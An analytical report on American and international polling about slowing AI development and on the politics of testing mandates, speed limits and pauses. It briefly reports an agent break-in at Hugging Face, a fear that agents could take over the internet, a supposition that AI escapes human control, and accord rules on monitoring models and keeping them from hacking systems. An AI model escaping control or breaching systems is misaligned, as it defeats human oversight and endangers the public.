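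Public opinion could also turn against AI. Barnett accepts that job losses and criminal uses of AI might offset its popularity. In the pandemic, waiting made the danger worse but also made people more willing to accept a lockdown, because they could see the deaths. Governments may face the same difficulty with AI, since a slowdown would be least disruptive before the public had seen much reason for one.

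Barnett thinks no one can identify when restraint would become impossible, so he recommends preparing early. Governments could track AI chips, develop ways to monitor how companies use them and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. These steps would be fairly cheap and wouldn't themselves halt AI development. They would serve much the same purpose as testing for infection, which can let a government avoid keeping everyone at home.

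## Public support for slowing AI and the price people accept

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but they may not want a law to slow it, and those who do may change their minds once they hear the downsides. Pollsters have often asked about the pace of AI and less often about slowing or pausing it. They have rarely asked whether people would support slowing it given a specific downside.

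### Polls on the pace of AI

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64 percent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. Only 8 percent of adults said AI was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. These figures are among the more trustworthy because the pollsters recruited people at random instead of letting them sign up, and the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points.

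Other polls vary widely on how many people think AI is moving too quickly. Fox News found in January that 59 percent of voters thought so, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Today's *Sanders says 97 percent of Americans want AI regulation* reports spring figures of 70 percent from Semafor and Gallup and 44 percent from Politico. Chance alone can't explain that 26-point gap, which probably comes from differences in wording and answer options. A poll that lets people say they aren't sure will usually find fewer who say "too fast".

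Polls also give conflicting results on age. People under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But in an Economist/YouGov poll from May, 79 percent of people aged 65 and over thought AI was advancing too quickly, the highest share of any age group (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*).

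It isn't always clear what people mean by "too fast", either. In late 2025 Anthropic commissioned a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, and 64 percent worried that AI would displace jobs. Respondents were more concerned about criminals, terrorists or governments misusing AI than about AI "going rogue". A bookkeeper who fears for her job may say AI is moving too fast but want help retraining, not a limit on how companies train their models.

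### Slowing, pausing and banning

Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66 percent of Americans agreed that AI should slow down. Most voters already held this view in 2023, when 72 percent preferred slowing down in another poll the memo includes.

People can want slower AI development without wanting Congress to bring it about. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, men and voters over 65 preferred Congress to take control of AI development, while women and younger voters preferred the industry to monitor itself. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI. Still, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found in August that 59 percent wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

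The strongest proposal that pollsters have tested is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. The progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal in early September 2026. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and 63 percent among Republicans.

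The Republican figure is surprising, because only 54 percent of Republicans told AP-NORC later that month that AI was developing too fast. The samples differ, but some people evidently support pausing a technology whose pace doesn't bother them. This may be partly because people tend to agree with a proposal when a pollster describes it. The question also combined the pause with the ban, and a voter might like the ban without having a strong view about the pause.

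Two other polls also found that majorities favored limits on AI development. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, reported in October 2025 that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters, telling them that superintelligence meant AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

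But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. This is compatible with the support for a pause, because someone who would prefer a slowdown may well say yes to a pause if the only alternative offered is to carry on as before. Support for a pause in a yes-or-no question therefore includes many people who would accept a slowdown instead.

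Polling on these questions is thinner outside the United States. The best international evidence comes from a seven-country experiment, which concerns regulation more generally.

### When the question mentions a cost

A few American polls ask people to choose between caution and speed on AI, and tell them something they would lose by choosing caution. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports one of them, the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that favors regulation, cites two more. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked about China.

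| Survey | What people chose | Stated cost or threat | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, cited by Demand Progress | Government priority for AI safety | Slower development | 80% |
| Axios Harris | Businesses getting AI right | Slower progress | 77% |
| Another poll cited by Demand Progress | More government oversight of AI companies | Slower AI progress | 57% |
| America's New Majority Project | Policies that limit AI development | China becoming the world leader in AI | 50% |

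Support is lower when the question mentions government oversight than when it mentions safety or getting things right, which hardly anyone opposes. The alternative offered in the Axios Harris question, rushing development and risking mistakes, was also rather unattractive.

The bigger problem is that "slower progress" is not much of a sacrifice for someone who already thinks AI is developing too fast, because it is what they want. The first three rows therefore show that people want AI to be safer and to develop more slowly, but not that they would give up anything they value for it.

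Many voters care about not losing to China on AI, and some change their answers when a poll raises that threat. America's New Majority Project asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of Chinese dominance in AI. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent. That is a large shift for one argument, but people heard only the case for speed, and half still preferred limits.

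In a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, conducted between 3 and 7 April 2026, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if they might give China the lead, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even on those terms. These voters probably do care about the lead, since majorities in the firm's March 2025 survey wanted the United States to keep it and to slow China down.

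Voters may also care less about keeping America's lead in AI than politicians suppose, because few of them think the United States has one. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and a third weren't sure. Pew also found that 43 percent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The share was 56 percent among people aged 65 and over and 26 percent among those under 30.

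None of the surveys here covers the other downsides of slowing AI that economists worry about, such as lower growth or fewer medical advances. It would be strange to ask about job losses as a downside, since Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans thought AI itself would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years.

Asking people to accept slower medical progress would be a much harder test of their support for slowing AI. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that curing disease was the public's greatest hope for AI in Anthropic's survey. A pollster could ask whether people would wait an extra year for a new cancer treatment in return for a lower risk of catastrophe. The answers would reveal far more about tolerance for a slowdown than another poll on whether AI is moving too fast.

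The only dollar figure in these polls is a cost of expanding AI. In one poll that RealClearPolling describes, only 12 percent of people supported a data center if it would raise monthly energy prices by $50. Voters who won't pay $50 a month to expand AI might not pay much to restrain it either. Jones's $100 billion a year of safety spending would cost about $25 a month per American, but none of these pollsters asked whether people would pay that. If they had, hypothetical bias would probably have inflated the number who said yes.

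### A choice experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 adults in seven countries to choose between safety and innovation. The survey ran in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Each person read a short, balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, then chose three times between two proposals for regulating it. They did the same for policing and for warfare, which made nine choices in all. The proposals differed in up to three ways:

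- The aim was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either governments or technology firms would develop the regulation.
- The regulation would apply either nationally or internationally.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, or roughly 56 percent of the time versus 44 percent. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national regulation were about a quarter as strong.

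When the two aims competed directly, people preferred safety by more than 12 points. In about 43 percent of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. The whole gap has to come from the other 57 percent. Dividing 12 by 0.57 gives 21 points, so in those pairs people picked the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time and the innovation proposal about 40 percent.

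That preference is clear but much weaker than the 77 or 80 percent in the American polls. One reason is that the experiment also described AI's potential benefits. Another is that the main analysis includes inattentive respondents, whose largely random answers pull the result toward an even split, so the true preference is probably somewhat stronger than 60 to 40.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Respondents in China also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant. If they had no preference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may value technology-driven growth more.

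A long pause would most need the agreement of China and the United States, but respondents there were the least enthusiastic about international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international regulation.

Elites, whom Lundgren and Tallberg define as highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, also preferred safety less strongly than everyone else. In the pandemic, by contrast, graduates and people with high incomes were the most willing to give up rights. Perhaps professionals expect to gain more from AI, or worry less about it. The people closest to policy may underestimate how cautious the public is.

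Across the seven countries, left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally favoured safety more strongly. If that relationship holds over time, a serious accident could change opinion quickly, as Lundgren and Tallberg note has happened with nuclear power.

The experiment doesn't measure how much people would pay, because its proposals had no price, unlike those in the Dutch lockdown experiment, which included a corona tax. "Technological innovation" is also vaguer than a higher salary or a new drug, so it is easier to vote against.

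The experiment also didn't have anyone choose a pause, or even a slowdown. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not the training of frontier models. Someone who wants strict rules on police use of facial recognition might be happy for companies to build more capable models. The experiment is evidence that people in most of these countries want cautious regulation of AI, but it doesn't show whether they would accept a halt to its development.

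### How much AI matters to voters

Politicians can ignore an opinion that doesn't affect how people vote. *The Argument*, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

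A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two priorities. About 2 percent thought extinction was likely and included AI. So about 7 percent of those who expected extinction included AI, compared with 6 percent of all voters. The numbers are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat it as a political priority.

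It's hard to believe that so many people sincerely expected extinction but cared more about something else. Some may have agreed with an alarming statement without thinking much about it. Others may have thought the danger was decades away, or that no politician could do anything about it. Jain argues that the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compares this to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it.

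In the spring of 2020, people knew without being told that the virus was important, because it had already changed their daily lives. Slowing AI has broad support, but most voters did not consider it a priority in the early summer of 2026, before that year's most alarming news about AI.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He accused them of "gambling with our lives" and said many of his colleagues privately feared that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Researchers had given similar warnings before, but this one spread much further (Lichtenberg, *Why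 did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026).

Coxon's resignation doesn't seem to have changed what most Americans thought about the pace of AI. In May, YouGov found that 71 percent thought AI was moving too fast. In late July it found 63 percent, and in late September AP-NORC found 64 percent. The difference between the two YouGov polls is larger than any change after the resignation. Answers to Quinnipiac University's question about harm in daily life also barely changed between March and September.

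The 68 percent support for the Sanders and Casar bill can't be credited to Coxon either. The two politicians announced the bill on 3 September, and Data for Progress published its poll on 9 September, one day after Coxon resigned. The pollster must therefore have questioned most, and probably all, of its respondents before they could have heard of him.

Americans had been turning against AI for months. Nearly four in ten told Bentley University and Gallup in 2026 that AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026. Rutgers found that the share angry about AI grew from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. YouGov published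 *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after that September's warnings, but worry may have been building in Britain for some time too.

Coxon may still have made people who already thought AI was moving too fast care more about the issue, which a poll question about pace can't measure. The best test would be to repeat *The Argument*'s question about voters' top two issues. Even then, Coxon's influence would be hard to separate from that of Dario Amodei, who called for a slowdown four days later, or from that of the midterm election campaign.

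### Worried people who keep using AI

Americans have become more worried about AI while using it more. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 48 percent of voters used AI at least monthly, up 6 points since June, and 63 percent were extremely or very worried about it, up 7 points in two years. An Ipsos poll cited in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* found that 63 percent of adults were nervous about products that use AI and that 63 percent expected to use AI tools more in the future.

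The Rutgers survey suggests that people who use AI worry about it too, and that the worry will not disappear as others get used to it. Forty-eight percent of people who used AI every day were worried about it, compared with half of all Americans.

People who keep using AI can still mean it when they tell pollsters that they fear it or want it to slow down. An accountant wouldn't protect herself by giving up AI, and she could miss a promotion if her colleagues kept using it. She can reasonably learn to use the latest model while hoping that the next one takes longer to arrive. In the Ipsos poll from March 2026, 66 percent agreed that AI development needed to slow down and 76 percent agreed that people needed to keep up with it, so at least 42 percent must have agreed with both.

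Most Americans still don't use AI regularly, which limits how much they would feel they were losing in a slowdown. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63 percent had used AI but only 23 percent used it regularly. A slowdown would also leave people the models they already have, so their continued use of AI is weak evidence that they would oppose one.

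## Whether governments can turn public support into limits on AI

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but by December 2026 no federal law limited how fast companies could develop it. Such a limit is politically feasible only if governments can adopt it, enforce it and keep it in place. Different people can stop them at each stage.

In the United States, the president can veto a bill, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override him. Once a limit is law, companies can frustrate enforcement by hiding what they do, and a rival country can make the law pointless by ignoring it. Later, a court, a new president or impatient voters can end it. Governments adopted the lockdowns of 2020 quickly and most people obeyed them, but about half of US states later weakened the powers used to impose them. Limits on AI have mostly failed earlier in the process, before becoming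 law.

### Emergency powers

Existing emergency laws let governors close businesses in March 2020. No such law covers the pace of AI development. In June 2026, though, the US government showed that it could act very quickly against particular models.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Chen (2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but took both models offline within a day (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

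Officials feared that people could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. They used export control law because the country has no AI safety law, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). The move was unprecedented. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former State Department adviser, examines its legal basis.

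The order took effect as fast as any lockdown, but it restricted the use of two finished models and left Anthropic free to train their successors. It also depended on the president's administration. Governors could impose lockdowns in 2020 even if the president disagreed, but they don't control exports, so a president who opposes slowing AI can leave export controls unused.

### Amodei's plan

Three months later, the head of the same company asked for limits on the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Two things had changed his mind. Progress had sped up sharply since the summer of 2026 as AI systems helped build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The break-in at Hugging Face had also convinced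 him that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could do catastrophic damage, and he thought such a group might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

His plan had three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with nearly the same access as employees, and check whether it kept its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
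3. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Companies would keep training new models throughout. Amodei believed that even an extra year or two before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft joined Altman and Musk in supporting the idea. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, did not support it and dismissed the risks as overblown.

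Antitrust law may prevent AI companies from slowing down together, even if they want to. It restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise to hold back better products could appear to harm customers. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, identified this as an obstacle. It describes four ways to make developers stop when a model shows dangerous abilities: public pressure, an agreement among the developers, the verdict of a shared auditor, or a law. A law should carry the least antitrust risk, since companies that obey the same law haven't made a deal with one another. Amodei calls some kinds of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

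By the end of November he was asking for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for one, which Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, summarizes:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers could block a model's release, or its training.
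- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to develop later ones until a waiting period had passed.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless their safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build AI safely.

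Yet Anthropic has already paused some of its own work. It put off the main stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It is also moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. Amodei rejects a halt for the whole industry, but his fifth principle could still stop a single company's training for months if its safety work fell behind.

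### Too self-serving or too weak

Some critics think the plan mainly serves Anthropic. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, believes Amodei is sincere. But *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that every proposal would benefit Anthropic, partly because competitors would have to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf's best point is that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, while the evaluators are there at a company's invitation. They also earn a fraction of what the company's engineers do, so Karpf expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks their relationship with the company will be closer to the one Arthur Andersen had as auditor of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in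 an accounting scandal.

This objection is strong against the voluntary version of September but weaker against the law Amodei outlined in November, which would make evaluators compulsory and let testers block training. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter rules and that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company interested only in weakening its rivals would have little reason to ask for either provision.

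David Sacks, an investor who has shaped much of the Trump administration's AI policy, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning seeking rules that would protect established companies from newcomers. Sacks also pointed out that a company worried about its own models can slow down without anyone's permission, but a company that does so may fall behind its competitors. Amodei describes six weeks as a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

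Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected a short delay to do the company much harm.

Other critics want AI development to stop altogether. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticized Anthropic's own version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström supposes that AI will escape human control after six more generations, in which case the delays would total 6 × 14 = 84 days and give everyone less than three months of extra life.

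The same calculation gives a better result for the legal waiting period, which Amodei would initially set at 60 to 90 days. Six generations would then take 360 to 540 days longer, or about 12 to 18 months. That is within the year or two Amodei hopes for, but it is the most the rule could add over six generations, because engineers and older models would keep working during each wait. Häggström complains that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also finds Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, but he agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability.

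### Trump's rejection and the White House accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei published his first essay. He was worried about losing America's lead over China and told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but didn't say what kind. The next day, he phoned Huang at a conference and called the warnings "a hoax".

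Just over two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. The name uses the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt that day in place of "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

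1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Models should also not hack into systems that nobody meant them to enter.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the controls again.
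4. A committee of independent board members to oversee the process and receive everyone's reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast they may improve their models. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord does say that laws or regulations might eventually make sense.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the document's terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Trump had therefore kept his position on speed and found a form of safety policy that both Huang, who saw no need for a slowdown, and Amodei, who had called for one, could sign.

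Karpf's objection to voluntary monitoring also applies here. The outside auditor is the most useful part of the accord, but a company could dismiss an inconvenient auditor without breaking any law. The accord may be most valuable as a precedent, because companies that have publicly accepted outside audits will find it harder to argue that compulsory audits are unworkable.

### China

Amodei's third step depends on governments that he doesn't trust. He also wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips, two aims that are in tension. The Chinese government has been developing its own rules for AI. In mid-September, Garekar thought global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident.

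The Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, visited the United States later that month. Amodei credits the White House with steps toward a hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country.

The think tank IFP goes further, recommending that the two countries write joint guidelines for managing the risks of rapid progress and prepare ways to verify that each follows them. Work on verification would be useful even if no agreement followed soon, because neither government is likely to accept a limit unless it can check that the other is complying.

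### Congress, the states and the midterm elections

Congressional leaders reacted more warmly than Trump did. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" and a meeting with the industry, and he shared Trump's concern about China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for decisive action to slow AI development. Neither made concrete proposals, and even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies had repeatedly failed in Congress.

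Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had drafted a bipartisan Great American AI Act by June (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The bill from Sanders and Casar went much further, with a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Amodei supports three AI chip bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) as part of his plan to restrain China. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, argues that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single lab or company.

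California and New York have gone further than the accord by passing binding laws, but these laws require companies to disclose information, not to slow down. Frontier developers must publish reports on what their models can do and a safety framework that explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

A federal law could undo state limits on AI, and if it were weaker than the state laws it overrode, the public would have less protection than before. In 2025 some politicians tried to stop states from regulating AI without putting any federal rules in their place. Amodei publicly opposed this, and he now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

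In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. AI had become a major issue in the campaign, and Garekar reported growing pressure on lawmakers to act. Democratic control probably makes strong legislation more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it. His veto now matters more than the reluctance of congressional leaders, so the new law most likely to pass is probably one that requires something he has already endorsed as a voluntary measure, such as outside audits.

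### Data centers

Communities across the United States are trying to block data centers without waiting for the federal government to act. They blame the centers for using up farmland and water and for raising electricity bills. Politicians in both parties have been distancing themselves from the projects, though Trump still supports the projects.

A town that turns a data center away gives up construction work and tax revenue. This is better evidence that people will accept economic losses to restrict AI than a poll, whose respondents give up nothing. But the residents may mostly be trying to avoid harm from the data center itself. A farmer who fears for his well can oppose it without having any view on how capable the next AI model should be.

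In June, Amodei called the opposition "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If he is right, some of the people protesting at planning meetings would also support limits on AI itself, which local officials have no power to impose.

Local bans on data centers are a poor way to slow frontier AI. A company that one county refuses can build in another. If so many places refused that computing power ran short, the shortage would affect people using today's models as well as companies training new ones, whereas a rule on training would not affect those users.

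### The pandemic as a political argument

Opponents of a slowdown have also used Covid-19 as a warning. In The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), Gary Bauer, a conservative activist and former presidential candidate, asked whether the alarm over AI was "this election year's COVID". He accused Democratic governors of using the virus as an excuse to shut down the economy while Trump was running for re-election, and suspected that Democrats were spreading fear about AI and data centers for the same purpose before the midterms.

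The history is partly wrong, since Republican governors such as Mike DeWine of Ohio also closed businesses. The comparison also doesn't explain why the heads of the largest AI companies, who stood to lose a great deal of money, were among those warning about AI. Bauer doesn't claim that AI is harmless, and he wants developers to be as careful as possible and data centers to provide their own power and water. But he thinks a sudden stop would benefit China, and he asks readers to imagine American scientists refusing to work on the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

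His column shows how distrust left over from the pandemic can shape reactions to a new danger. Readers who believe that officials exaggerated the virus to gain power can easily explain warnings about AI the same way. But the argument doesn't seem to have persuaded most Republicans. In a poll taken two weeks later, a small majority of them still thought AI was developing too fast.

Supporters of limits on AI have a harder time using the pandemic as an argument. Jones cites it in favor of action, but he argues for spending money on safety and says little about restrictions. When Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on AI that September, he talked about safety, children and jobs. Amodei's comparison is with bank supervision, which most people never notice. Reminding voters of closed schools would probably not help a cause that currently has support in both parties.

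### What three measures would ask of the public

Mandatory testing, a speed limit and a pause would all delay AI, so they can be compared using the earlier estimates of what a delay costs. If AI would raise economic growth from 2 to 3 percent a year, a one-year delay would cost each American about $850 a year from then on. The table assumes three months of tests before each release, a speed limit based on Amodei's waiting period over six generations of models, and a one-year pause.

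| Measure | Longest delay | Yearly cost per American | What people would have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | 3 months | $210 | The testers |
| Speed limit | 12 to 18 months | $850 to $1,250 | Inspectors inside the companies |
| One-year pause | 12 months | $850 | That it will end on time and that rivals will observe it |

Testing causes little delay overall because the delays don't add up. If a company can train its next model while testers examine the current one, the public gets each model three months later than it otherwise would. Under the waiting period, a late start for one generation also delays the next, so the total delay grows.

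The speed limit could therefore cost as much as a one-year pause or more, although it sounds milder. But the cost would be spread over several years while better models kept arriving, so few people would notice what they had missed. During a pause, they would see progress stop on a particular date, and cancer patients could reasonably ask how many more months they had to wait. Each additional year of a pause after the first would also add about $850 to the yearly cost.

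Of the three, testing faces the fewest obstacles. Six companies have accepted outside checks in principle, two states have disclosure laws to build on, and people are used to governments testing drugs before they go on sale. The weak point of testing is the testers' independence. If testers depend on the companies for access or future jobs, the law will reassure the public without protecting it.

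A speed limit would be much harder to enforce. AI companies have long used their models for routine tasks such as writing code to filter data, and Amodei admits that the law would have to draw a line somewhere between this and models that build their successors unaided. An outsider can see when a company releases a model but not which model helped an engineer with an experiment. The rule would depend on evaluators inside every frontier company, and it wouldn't apply to companies in countries that didn't adopt it.

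A general pause needs the most agreement. While Trump is president, supporters would have to change his mind or win a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress, and a long pause would also need China's cooperation. Pauses for individual companies could come sooner, through a testing law. If testers had the power to block training, a company whose model kept failing would have to stop training until it fixed the problem, without Congress having to vote for a pause.
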